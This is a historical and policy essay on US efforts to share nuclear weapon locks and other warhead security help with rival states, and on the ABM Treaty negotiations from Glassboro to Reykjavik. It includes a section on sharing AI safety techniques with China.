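He expected the new equipment to give "probably decisive protection" against a lone individual and to deter troops from acting without orders. He did not address the legal and political questions. A seized weapon would be safe only if it destroyed itself when tampered with, and such a self-destruct mechanism needed more research.

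Wiesner argued that locks need not slow the use of a weapon, because any level of command could hold the number that unlocked it. In an emergency, leaders could release the number to the American custodian with the unit, and the weapon would be as ready as before. The whole programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

He also recommended building an improved lock into the electronics of all future weapons. Later designers developed this idea much further. One, quoted by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), wanted locks to be extremely difficult to bypass. An engineer needs to know a good deal about a weapon to fit such a lock.

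### Why an enemy's locks are worth having

Locks on American nuclear weapons cannot stop a Soviet officer from launching without authorisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has a 0.2% annual chance of an unauthorised launch, and that locks cut this chance by three quarters. American locks alone lower the combined risk from about 0.4% to 0.25%. Soviet locks lower it by the same amount again, to 0.1%, and Americans benefit from that reduction without paying for it.

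The rival also seems to benefit on balance. In terms of the earlier inequality, it gives up almost no military value, because its leaders can still fire every weapon, and it discloses nothing if it builds the lock itself. It may lose a little leverage from danger if its opponents had feared its rogue officers as well as its deliberate threats, but rulers who worry about controlling their own generals will hardly mind.

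Helping a rival secure its warheads can expose secrets on both sides. An engineer who advises on a lock inside a warhead learns something about the warhead, so the recipient may suspect that he will report its weak points or leave behind a hidden way to disable it. The country giving the advice fears that explaining how its locks work will also teach the rival how to defeat them.

### Sharing an idea and sharing know-how

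An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere would endanger everyone, yet the United States has helped some nuclear rivals with safety and security and withheld help from others. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) compares four cases, using archives and 20 interviews, and argues that whether the United States helped depended on how complicated the technology was.

Once engineers know that someone has put a simple safety device, such as a combination lock, on a bomb, they can design their own. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and can never fully write down. They pass it on by working with people, and when the subject is nuclear weapons, they have to judge in each conversation how much they can explain without giving away a secret. Ding argues that they do this only where earlier technical cooperation has built trust.

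| Recipient | What was at issue | Contact between specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, from 1962 | The idea of a physical lock | Occasional, at conferences | Soviet locks appeared some years later, for disputed reasons |
| China, 1990–1999 | More complex safety and security methods | Longstanding in basic science, thin on weapons | Little transfer before contacts broke down |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Locks and other help with security | Very little | Equipment and training, but no American locks |
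| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security | Regular, between weapons laboratories | A sustained exchange |

The theory fits all four cases, but four are too few to separate the effects of complexity and trust from those of everything else that differed between them. The Soviet Union of 1962 was a hostile superpower that took no American help openly. Russia in the 1990s was poor and, for a time, friendly. Pakistan was a new nuclear state whose programme the United States had tried to prevent. The table is also consistent with the view that politics decided every case and that engineers' trust was only a result.

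### What the Soviet Union may have learned

McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke at an arms control symposium to which Kennedy had sent greetings. The Michigan Daily (1962), a student newspaper, reported the speech the next morning. McNaughton described precautions that a country could take without negotiating. These included administrative rules ("you may not"), such as requiring at least two responsible people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon, and physical safeguards that make an action impossible ("you can not"). He also argued that fear of surprise attack would keep reinforcing itself until at least one side had time to think before firing.

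The newspaper's account doesn't mention coded locks or an invitation to Moscow, though the student reporter may have missed or cut them. A Soviet official who relied on this kind of press coverage would have learned a principle but not how to build anything. If Ding is right about simple devices, the principle might have been enough.

The idea could also spread by word of mouth. Ding follows it to a 1963 conference of Pugwash, a movement that brought together scientists from both blocs, and to a meeting in Chicago. Unlike an official offer, these private channels let a Soviet scientist bring a useful idea home without his government having to admit that it had accepted American advice.

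American officials themselves were unsure how much the Soviets had learned about American controls. In the mid-1960s, Soviet propaganda was accusing the United States of careless control over the weapons it kept with its allies. In *Letter From the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)*, Llewellyn Thompson proposed to McNaughton, by then an assistant secretary of defense, that the United States offer Moscow a reciprocal exchange of information on how each side controlled its weapons. Thompson thought the top Soviet leaders might not fully know how extensive American controls were. An offer might lead them to study those controls, "and might even lead them to review and to tighten their own arrangements".

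But that was his last argument, and he put the propaganda benefits first. He expected the Soviet government to refuse, which would weaken its position in the argument over who was careless. A rival has good reason to ignore an appeal to its interests that is also meant to embarrass it. But Thompson also saw that if Moscow refused the exchange, the United States could still give it information about American procedures.

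Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, finds that the Soviet Union began building its own electronic locks against unauthorised use into its strategic missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and that its tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. This timing is compatible with American influence, but Kramer, who worked from East German, Czechoslovak, Polish and Hungarian archives, gives a different reason for the locks.

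Kramer traces the Soviet interest in technical safeguards to the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet commander on the island asked for authority to prepare tactical nuclear missiles for launch. Moscow refused and the commander obeyed, but nothing on the weapons would have stopped him if he hadn't. Soviet leaders saw the danger without American prompting. Kramer calls his conclusions tentative because the most important documents are in Moscow.

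Changes in how the Soviet Union deployed its missiles offer another explanation for the locks. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how a special directorate of the Soviet defence ministry at first kept most warheads in storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. This separation guarded against unauthorised use. In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos with their warheads attached and handed the armed weapons over to the missile crews, which removed that protection. The locks that Kramer describes began to appear in the same years. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

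The two countries also fitted locks in different orders, which counts against simple copying. The United States began with weapons in Europe, many of them short-range and in allied hands, because it worried about allies. The Soviet Union began with strategic missiles and reached its tactical weapons later. It had less need to hurry in Eastern Europe, because Soviet troops alone guarded the warheads and Moscow rejected Romanian and Czechoslovak requests for a say in their use. Soviet engineers seem to have fitted locks first where their own problem was worst. They could have done that with a borrowed idea, so the order neither supports nor rules out American influence.

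A Soviet design document or memoir that credited the American disclosures would do much to settle the question. Podvig warns that documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents is almost non-existent, and notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain the principles of its command system to the United States. The evidence shows only that American officials disclosed a principle, that some of them hoped Moscow would act on it, and that the Soviet Union built something similar several years later, for reasons it may well have had already.

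Later accounts describe the case in more definite terms. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, says the United States "shared technology" with its main rival, and credits earlier contact between experts. That description fits Russia in the 1990s better than the Soviet Union in 1962.

### China: contact without know-how

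American and Chinese nuclear scientists had known each other for years before the 1990s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) records that a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, in July 1978. The following January, the Los Alamos director, Harold Agnew, talked with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang at a banquet in Washington. When asked what interested him, Agnew said "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. In 1980, after leaving the laboratory, Agnew gave a talk at Fudan University in China. His host invited him to return, and he accepted on condition that he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He became the first Westerner to visit the site, where he walked through the tunnels and collected rock samples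 for his former colleagues to analyse.

These contacts complicate RAND's claim that a lack of earlier engagement held back cooperation with China on nuclear locks. There was plenty of engagement, but most of it concerned particle physics, fusion and energy. Los Alamos took care to keep Chinese visitors away from classified work and sensitive facilities, so years of contact could still leave engineers unsure whether they could trust each other on warheads.

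During the 1990s, the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on the protection of nuclear materials. The contacts broke down at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. After that, any American who explained a safety device to a Chinese colleague risked looking like an accomplice. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft. He thinks it underestimates Chinese scientists and overlooks what cooperation achieved, including better security for China's nuclear materials. Hecker spent much of his career on such exchanges, which gives him long experience of them but also an interest in defending them.

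China had its own reasons to be cautious. A country with a small arsenal relies on its enemies not knowing exactly where its weapons are or how they work. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies to safety advisers as much as to inspectors, because both have to see the systems they are assessing.

Later work has kept to less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered subjects such as security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Both sides can discuss terrorism without discussing their own warheads or treating each other as the adversary. The American and Chinese governments also opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Official cooperation has since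 stopped, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear dangers. In July 2026 NTI brought experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks, part of a series that began in 2018.

### Pakistan and the fear of a hidden switch

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize them, and Pakistan's military rulers had at least as much reason to fear this. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, on items such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment. The United States did not supply permissive action links, because American lawyers saw legal obstacles and Pakistani officials suspected that an American device inside a warhead might contain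 a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapon.

The suspicion was reasonable. A permissive action link stops a weapon from working unless someone enters the right code, and a recipient who cannot inspect every part of the device cannot be sure who else has a working code. The supplier's assurance proves little, since a supplier who had built in a second code would give the same assurance. Goggles and helicopters do not raise this problem because they stay outside the weapon.

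Sharing only a general description of a lock would have avoided this problem too, because Pakistani engineers would have built the lock themselves and known everything in it. According to Ding, this works only for simple locks. To fit more advanced locks to their own warheads, the engineers would have needed American advice, and to get it they would have had to describe the warheads. This would have exposed their weaknesses to a government that had opposed their programme and was building closer ties with India.

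### Russia after the Soviet collapse

At the end of 1991 the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its nuclear weapons spread across several new states. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for help, and the Nunn-Lugar programme bought containers, armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving warheads, as well as machinery to dismantle missiles and submarines. Russian officers needed no persuading that the danger was real, since they were short of money to pay the men who guarded the weapons.

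The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the two governments agreed to in December 1994, allowed American and Russian weapons laboratories to share unclassified technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and theft. Ding traces the exchange until 2007. The laboratories' directors, including Hecker, had already visited each other's sites early in 1992, and their scientists had since worked together on other projects.

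Russian specialists had much the same fears as Pakistani ones, because a frank discussion of how a warhead might fail, or how a thief might reach it, reveals its weaknesses. The exchange made disclosure less risky by keeping classified material out and by letting people who already knew one another decide how far a conversation could go. Information also went both ways, so neither side was simply being examined by the other.

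Ding's argument is strongest in the Russian case, because it involved the most complex subject matter and the most trust. But trust among scientists did not outlast the political relationship. Russia let the main Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013, after more than twenty years of joint work.

### When safety makes a weapon easier to use

Some American policymakers had another reason for not giving Pakistan locks. According to RAND, they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over launch, and that this would raise the overall risk. Storing warheads apart from missiles is a crude but effective safeguard, and generals who had good locks might decide they could do without it.

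Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country keeps its weapons assembled for ten days a year, and that an unauthorised launch is possible only on those days. If a lock cuts the daily risk by 80%, the objection holds only if the country responds by keeping the weapons assembled for more than 50 days a year. If it keeps them assembled all year, the yearly risk is more than seven times what it was before the lock.

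The danger of sharing locks therefore depends on whether they lead a rival to keep its weapons readier for use. A rival that already plans to put its weapons on alert, or to assemble them as soon as a crisis begins, gets the full benefit of the lock without adding any new danger. Agnew, long out of office, told The New York Times in 2007 that any country that acquired nuclear weapons should be helped to get such locks, because preventing unauthorised use mattered most. His argument is persuasive for a state that has already decided to keep its weapons ready, but weaker for one that is still deciding.

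Wiesner's memorandum gives the objection some unintended support. He reassured American officers that locks need not reduce readiness. A general in another country could go further and conclude that locks would let him raise it.

The Soviet record favours Agnew. The Soviet Union put warheads on its missiles in the same years that the locks arrived, as the objection predicts, but Podvig attributes the change to new silo-based missiles, whose advantage was being ready to fire. The Soviet Union is unlikely to have left those missiles without warheads just because it had no locks. If he is right, the locks made an existing choice safer. Pakistan's choice was less settled, so American officials had more reason for the worry there.

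### An equivalent for AI

Jason Matheny, a former American intelligence research official who later became president of RAND, called for an AI equivalent of the lock, which the United States could share with its rivals. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body on which he served, did the same in 2021. The reasoning behind sharing the lock also applies to AI, because Americans could be among the victims if a Chinese military AI system failed in a crisis or a Chinese company lost control of a powerful model.

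The techniques carry over less easily to AI, because much of what makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful, whereas a lock adds nothing to the force of a bomb. RAND describes several ways this can happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it to follow Communist Party doctrine as well as to avoid harm. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can be used to train it to be better at them. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has occasionally suggested more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

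*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) makes the same point, using the term "capability externalities" for performance gains that are a by-product of safety work. It adds that evaluators testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon need to know which information would matter most, and no government wants to give a rival that list. The paper identifies verification methods and shared protocols as more promising areas for cooperation.

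RAND also revives the argument about readiness, saying that better seatbelts and brakes could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". Commanders are more likely to put a more reliable system to serious use, perhaps before it is reliable enough. The reasoning about Pakistan applies here too, because help with safety reduces the danger only if it does not lead the rival to use AI in many more places where failure would be disastrous. The rival has mostly not yet decided where to use AI.

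One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts this in part, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Independent discovery also limits the benefit of sharing. If a Chinese laboratory would have found a safety method by itself within six months, sharing it provides only six months of additional safety. The case for sharing is strongest for methods that bring rivals little commercial or military advantage, because rivals would be slow to find these methods themselves and would gain the least capability from them.

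RAND advises beginning with subjects that involve little technology, such as how each country manages risk, which dangerous abilities in a model should count as red lines, and what each has learned from setting up institutions to test AI. It thinks the United States could gain too, because all three Chinese regulations on AI in force when it wrote required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still debating. An exchange on incident reporting would benefit both sides, and neither would have to take apart the other's systems.

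These subjects resemble McNaughton's two-person rule more than a lock inside a warhead. A rival can adopt a reporting procedure after reading a description of it, without trusting the author, installing foreign software or revealing where its own systems fail. But procedures do little about failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent. If the most valuable techniques turn out to be complex, Ding's findings imply that specialists would need years of contact about AI safety itself before they could share them. The example of Los Alamos and China suggests that general scientific conferences would not be enough.

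Efforts since then have mostly been limited to ideas. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. This avoids many of the problems of transfer, because each country can improve its own systems without opening them to the other. Some people outside government have sought closer contact. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, describes unofficial work towards "common cause" on the danger that people could lose control of AI, and identifies the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 as the next chance to take it further. Kelly twice served on the staff of the National Security Council and Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre, so they can take ideas back to Washington much as the scientists at Pugwash could take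 them back to Moscow.

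## Missile defence from Glassboro to Reykjavik

In 1967 the United States asked the Soviet Union to limit its defences against nuclear missiles. This was a much bigger concession than fitting locks to nuclear weapons, which takes almost nothing from a country. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is a rocket that destroys an incoming warhead in flight. The Soviet Union had intercepted a ballistic missile in a test in 1961 and was building a defence around Moscow. The United States had a design but had not decided to build it. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), a briefing for the NATO allies, describes two interceptors, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan would hit warheads above the atmosphere, several hundred miles from its launch site. Sprint would target those that got through, at ranges of up to 25 miles.

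President Johnson did not want to build a missile defence system. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and he feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back while the Soviet Union did not. An agreement with Moscow would spare him both the cost and the political damage. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also thought that missile defences would leave neither country safer.

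### Why a defence can fail both sides

McNamara argued that each side deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack. If one side built a missile defence, the other would fear that its retaliation might no longer get through, and would build more missiles to make sure it did.

An example with invented numbers shows why the extra missiles could cost less than the defence. Country A can land 200 warheads on country B, which it thinks is enough to deter B. B then installs 100 interceptors. Each has an 80% chance of destroying the warhead it is aimed at, so together they stop 80 on average. A adds 80 warheads so that it can launch 280, lose 80 and still land 200. If a missile with one warhead costs the same as an interceptor with its share of the radars, A spends 80% as much as B. If each missile carries three warheads, A needs only 27 more missiles. At this interception rate,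 A spends less than B as long as each added warhead costs less than 1.25 times as much as an interceptor.

B may even end up worse off. A does not know how well B's interceptors work, so a cautious planner assumes that they all will and adds 100 warheads. If only half the interceptors work, 250 of A's 300 warheads get through, more than the 200 A had originally.

The defence also makes a crisis more dangerous. Suppose B strikes first and destroys three quarters of A's 280 warheads. B's 100 interceptors then face the remaining 70, so 30 warheads meet two interceptors each and 40 meet one. About nine get through, compared with all 70 if B had no defence. Interceptors that do little against a full attack can thus stop most of the warheads a damaged force has left. This gives B a reason to strike first in a crisis, and A a reason to fire before B does.

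The argument depends on prices and performance as well as logic. It would fail if interceptors became much cheaper than warheads, or if the attacker had very few warheads.

### Kosygin's objections

Johnson met Kosygin, the Soviet premier, on 23 and 25 June 1967 at Glassboro State College in New Jersey. At lunch on the first day, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, a State Department summary by Read, records that Kosygin replied as if McNamara had proposed limiting only defences. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans would consider the whole arms race, including offensive weapons. McNamara repeated that he meant both.

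Johnson tried to clear up the misunderstanding that afternoon. Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin had already complained that the speech showed a commercial approach to the problem. Two days later, Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin said he saw little prospect of progress on arms while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

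The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the failure to inexperience, arguing that Soviet generals kept nuclear strategy to themselves, so the party's leaders had probably never heard in any detail how offence and defence affect each other. But Kosygin had discussed this in London four months earlier with the prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), American notes taken from the British record, reports him saying he fully understood that one side's defences led the other to build new offensive weapons. He also knew that defences were expensive.

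Kosygin understood the argument and thought it immoral. He called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". If every country could perfect its defences, he said, mankind could live in peace. McNamara had raised cost to show that a defence would not work, but Kosygin took this as a preference for killing people over protecting them.

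He also had a practical objection, which was harder to answer. If governments gave up defences, he said, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons. In the example, B's interceptors give A a reason to buy more warheads, but banning interceptors does not stop A from buying more warheads anyway. The United States still had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union in 1967, so Soviet leaders could suspect that the Americans wanted to stop the competition while they were ahead.

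The setting made persuasion harder. In August Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that Johnson had made a mistake in asking McNamara to speak in front of so many people. Dobrynin thought the audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two men talked privately. The lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin added that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that a diplomat could hardly counter the technical arguments raised by opponents of an agreement.

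Washington was divided too, and Johnson had not settled the question of missile defence with his own generals when McNamara asked Kosygin to overrule the Soviet ones. On 4 January Johnson had discussed it with McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the science advisers of three presidents, whom the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists as present. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was warning that the Moscow defence and the growing Soviet missile force could together weaken America's ability to retaliate.

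### From refusal to the 1972 treaty

Some Soviet officials had accepted much of the American case before Glassboro. *On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023), a Soviet diplomat's memoir, describes how Kirill Novikov, a department head at the foreign ministry, concluded that no system could cover the country and that trying to build one would provoke the Americans to add missiles. American officials had been proposing a mutual halt since January 1964, and Novikov told Timerbaev to collect every such approach, including some made through the scientists' movement Pugwash. In late 1965 or early 1966, when the file was thick enough, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, used it to ask the party leadership for a full review.

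The request caused an uproar. Alexander Shchukin, a senior scientist and one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet system, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, with some sarcasm, "how can one forbid defense?" Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans on limiting defences together with offensive weapons. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, was unenthusiastic about combining them.

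The Americans had also changed their minds by the time of Glassboro, where Johnson and McNamara proposed limiting offensive missiles and missile defences together, an idea Foster had received coolly. Later in 1967 the United States decided to build a light missile defence, mainly against China. On 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Washington and Moscow announced that they would negotiate on both offensive and defensive systems. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and the talks did not begin until late 1969.

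By then Richard Nixon was president and wanted a larger system, Safeguard, with twelve sites. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes what happened next. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Defence officials who had wanted all twelve sites decided that Congress would not pay for them and began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet side accepted low limits in principle at once. The Pentagon then reconsidered and in 1971 demanded four American sites to one Soviet site. Moscow insisted on equal numbers and got them.

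Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. Its main terms were these:

- Neither country could build a defence of its whole territory.
- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each.
- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for directing a nationwide defence.
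- Neither side could test or deploy novel systems, such as interceptors based in space, though research that stopped short of testing remained legal.
- Either side could withdraw if it decided that its "supreme interests" were in danger.

The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked a full test ban. A nationwide defence needs large radars, which take years to build and which satellites can detect, so neither side had to admit inspectors. In the earlier inequality, this means the harm from disclosure was close to zero and the risk of being cheated was small.

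Kosygin also got part of the link he had asked for. A separate interim agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was then fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), American notes for explaining the agreements, this was the only offensive programme the United States had under way. The programme had grown partly out of worry about Soviet defences. The treaty would now keep those defences very small, but the United States went ahead with the extra warheads, an outcome similar to one Kosygin had predicted in London.

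### Why Moscow changed its mind

One explanation gives scientists much of the credit. On this account, American specialists developed the case against missile defence and spread it to the Soviet Union, where it shaped official thinking. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes this kind of argument in a book, and *Unarmed Forces*, a review of it in Physics Today, finds his case for the influence of transnational movements powerful. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel describes conversations in 1964 in which Americans argued that defences would fail against a determined enemy and speed up the arms race. Two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped to persuade their government. Pugwash, which began in 1957, has been a model for later unofficial dialogues, including American-Chinese ones on AI.

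Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, examines each step in Evangelista's evidence. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Rani finds strong evidence that the talks changed some scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that those scientists then persuaded the government. They had access to the leadership, but hardly any record survives of what they told it.

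A meeting in Moscow in December 1967 shows what such talks could offer that a summit lunch could not. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) records three days of conversation, with Soviet officials among those listening silently at the back of the room. The Soviet hosts' revised agenda included ways of reducing missile defences and keeping them "thin". Jack Ruina, an American engineer, told the hosts that Soviet work on defences had made it hard for American opponents of missile defence to win their argument at home.

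Shchukin was there too, and this time he asked questions. He asked whether defences had really led the Americans to put several warheads on each missile. George Rathjens, an American arms control specialist, said they had, and that the United States was perhaps overreacting. Shchukin then asked whether the two countries could abolish offensive weapons and keep their defences. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, thought defences would be harmless only if offensive weapons were eliminated completely. Another Soviet participant, Vladimir Khvostov, said he was pleased to hear Americans discussing offence and defence together, which he had not heard them do in 1964.

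In a draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences from September 1972, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty and five other agreements, including the test ban and the biological weapons ban, among the results of Pugwash proposals. The report is quoted in slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Millionshchikov was reporting on fifteen years of his own movement's work, so he had reason to overstate its influence.

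Soviet leaders may have decided that the technology did not work. Novikov already believed that a system covering the whole country was virtually impossible, and Kosygin said in London that he did not want to build one because of the cost. If by 1969 they no longer expected to build a useful defence, they lost little by signing the treaty and would have signed it whether or not they accepted the American theory. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the scientists' arguments were needed to overcome some remaining official optimism.

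The American programme may also have put pressure on Moscow. The Soviet Union refused to set a date for talks in June 1967, when the United States had no plan to deploy, but agreed to talks within a year of the American decision to build. Nixon's defence officials were confident that American electronics would produce a far better system than the Soviet one. If Soviet leaders believed that too, they had good reason to settle for low limits. But Dobrynin's instructions of March 1966 came well before the American decision, so the programme cannot explain why Moscow first took an interest. The Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles, so by 1972 a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority, as it would have in 1967. That would have made an agreement more attractive whichever of these explanations is right.

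Soviet records could help to show whether technical trouble, American pressure or learning was decisive. If it was technical trouble, test reports and budgets should show leaders losing faith in their system before mid-1968 and cutting it without waiting for a treaty. If it was American pressure, Politburo papers should discuss Safeguard often, and Soviet negotiators should have toughened their terms after it nearly failed in the Senate. They instead accepted low limits eight months later, although they may have wanted to secure a good offer before Congress changed its mind. The best evidence for learning would be a leader who believed that a Soviet defence could work but opposed it because of how the Americans would respond.

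On the evidence so far, doubts about the technology probably did the most to make the treaty acceptable, because they meant there was little to give up. American persuasion gave Soviet officials a reason to seek a mutual limit rather than just let their own programme shrink. Timerbaev's account suggests that diplomats as well as scientists passed on the idea, though he wrote it decades later and was describing his own colleagues' foresight.

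### Reagan's offer to share

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a partly space-based missile defence, and offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists advised against building a copy. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall that Sagdeev led several Soviet studies that recommended much cheaper countermeasures. This was the response to expect if McNamara's argument was right.

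Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory.

The two governments had swapped positions on missile defence since Glassboro. Reagan said it was not civilised to protect people only by threatening to slaughter others, which was close to what Kosygin had told the British. Gorbachev made McNamara's argument. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said the leaders who made the treaty had recognised that an effective defence was impossible, and that trying to build one would only fuel the arms race and prevent reductions.

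Reagan proposed a new treaty under which the two countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defences. Gorbachev said he could not take the idea seriously. The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even "milk factories", he said, and giving away its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". The American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that afternoon records Reagan's reply that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

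Reagan tried a better argument the next morning. He said the United States would share its missile defence "out of our own self-interest", because a defence that everyone had would threaten no one. This appealed to common interest, and Reagan may well have meant it, but it did not address Gorbachev's point about how the American government actually treated Soviet requests for technology.

The order of events made the offer even harder to accept. In the final American proposal, both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles by the end of 1996 and could deploy defences only after that. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, so the Soviet Union would have destroyed its missiles relying on a promise that a later president and Congress would have to keep. By then it would have had less power to make them keep it.

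Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing would leave the Soviet Union better off by 100, and that an American refusal to share, once the missiles were gone, would leave it worse off by 300. The Soviet Union should accept only if it thinks the chance that the United States would share is above 75%. Gorbachev's remark about milk factories was therefore a serious argument, because it was evidence that the real chance was far lower. A treaty would have made the promise harder to break, but it would not have guaranteed sharing, because a future government could withdraw or dispute what "sharing the benefits" meant. And as with nuclear locks, a full explanation of how the defence worked would also have shown how to defeat it.

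The Reykjavik meeting failed because Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on limits to SDI testing. *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet record, shows them discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, then arguing over whether to include the word "laboratory", which would have ruled out tests in space. Reagan rejected the word because he had promised Americans that he would pursue SDI, and he asked Gorbachev to yield as a personal favour. Gorbachev said that if he let the Americans test in space, people in Moscow would call him "a fool and irresponsible leader".

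Gorbachev had said the day before that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, because the Soviets had a different and cheaper answer to it. That is hard to reconcile with his refusing such a large agreement over SDI. He may have been bluffing, or he may have thought countermeasures would work only as long as the Soviet Union kept plenty of missiles, which the agreement would have taken away.

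Gorbachev's demand had a major advantage over Reagan's promise because a test in space is hard to hide. The Soviet Union could have seen a violation early and stopped dismantling its missiles. Reagan might have made his promise to share more believable by splitting the bargain into small steps, as Jervis advises. For example, he could have approved the drilling equipment or opened some of the research to Soviet scientists before asking the Soviet Union to give up any missiles. Instead, Gorbachev had to accept or refuse the whole promise at once.

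### The American withdrawal

The treaty survived Reykjavik and a Soviet violation. The Soviet Union had built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Von Hippel and colleagues report that American visitors in 1987 found it unsuited to directing a missile defence. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down.

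American officials had prepared from the start for the possibility of leaving the ABM Treaty, and had insisted on a withdrawal clause that Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. Supporters of missile defence in the Pentagon regarded the treaty as a way to hold back the Soviet Union until American technology and Congress were ready. The 1972 briefing notes state that the United States could leave if Soviet missiles came to threaten its ability to retaliate, and add, "Nothing is lost; in fact, we gain time to develop hard-site defense", meaning defences for missile silos.

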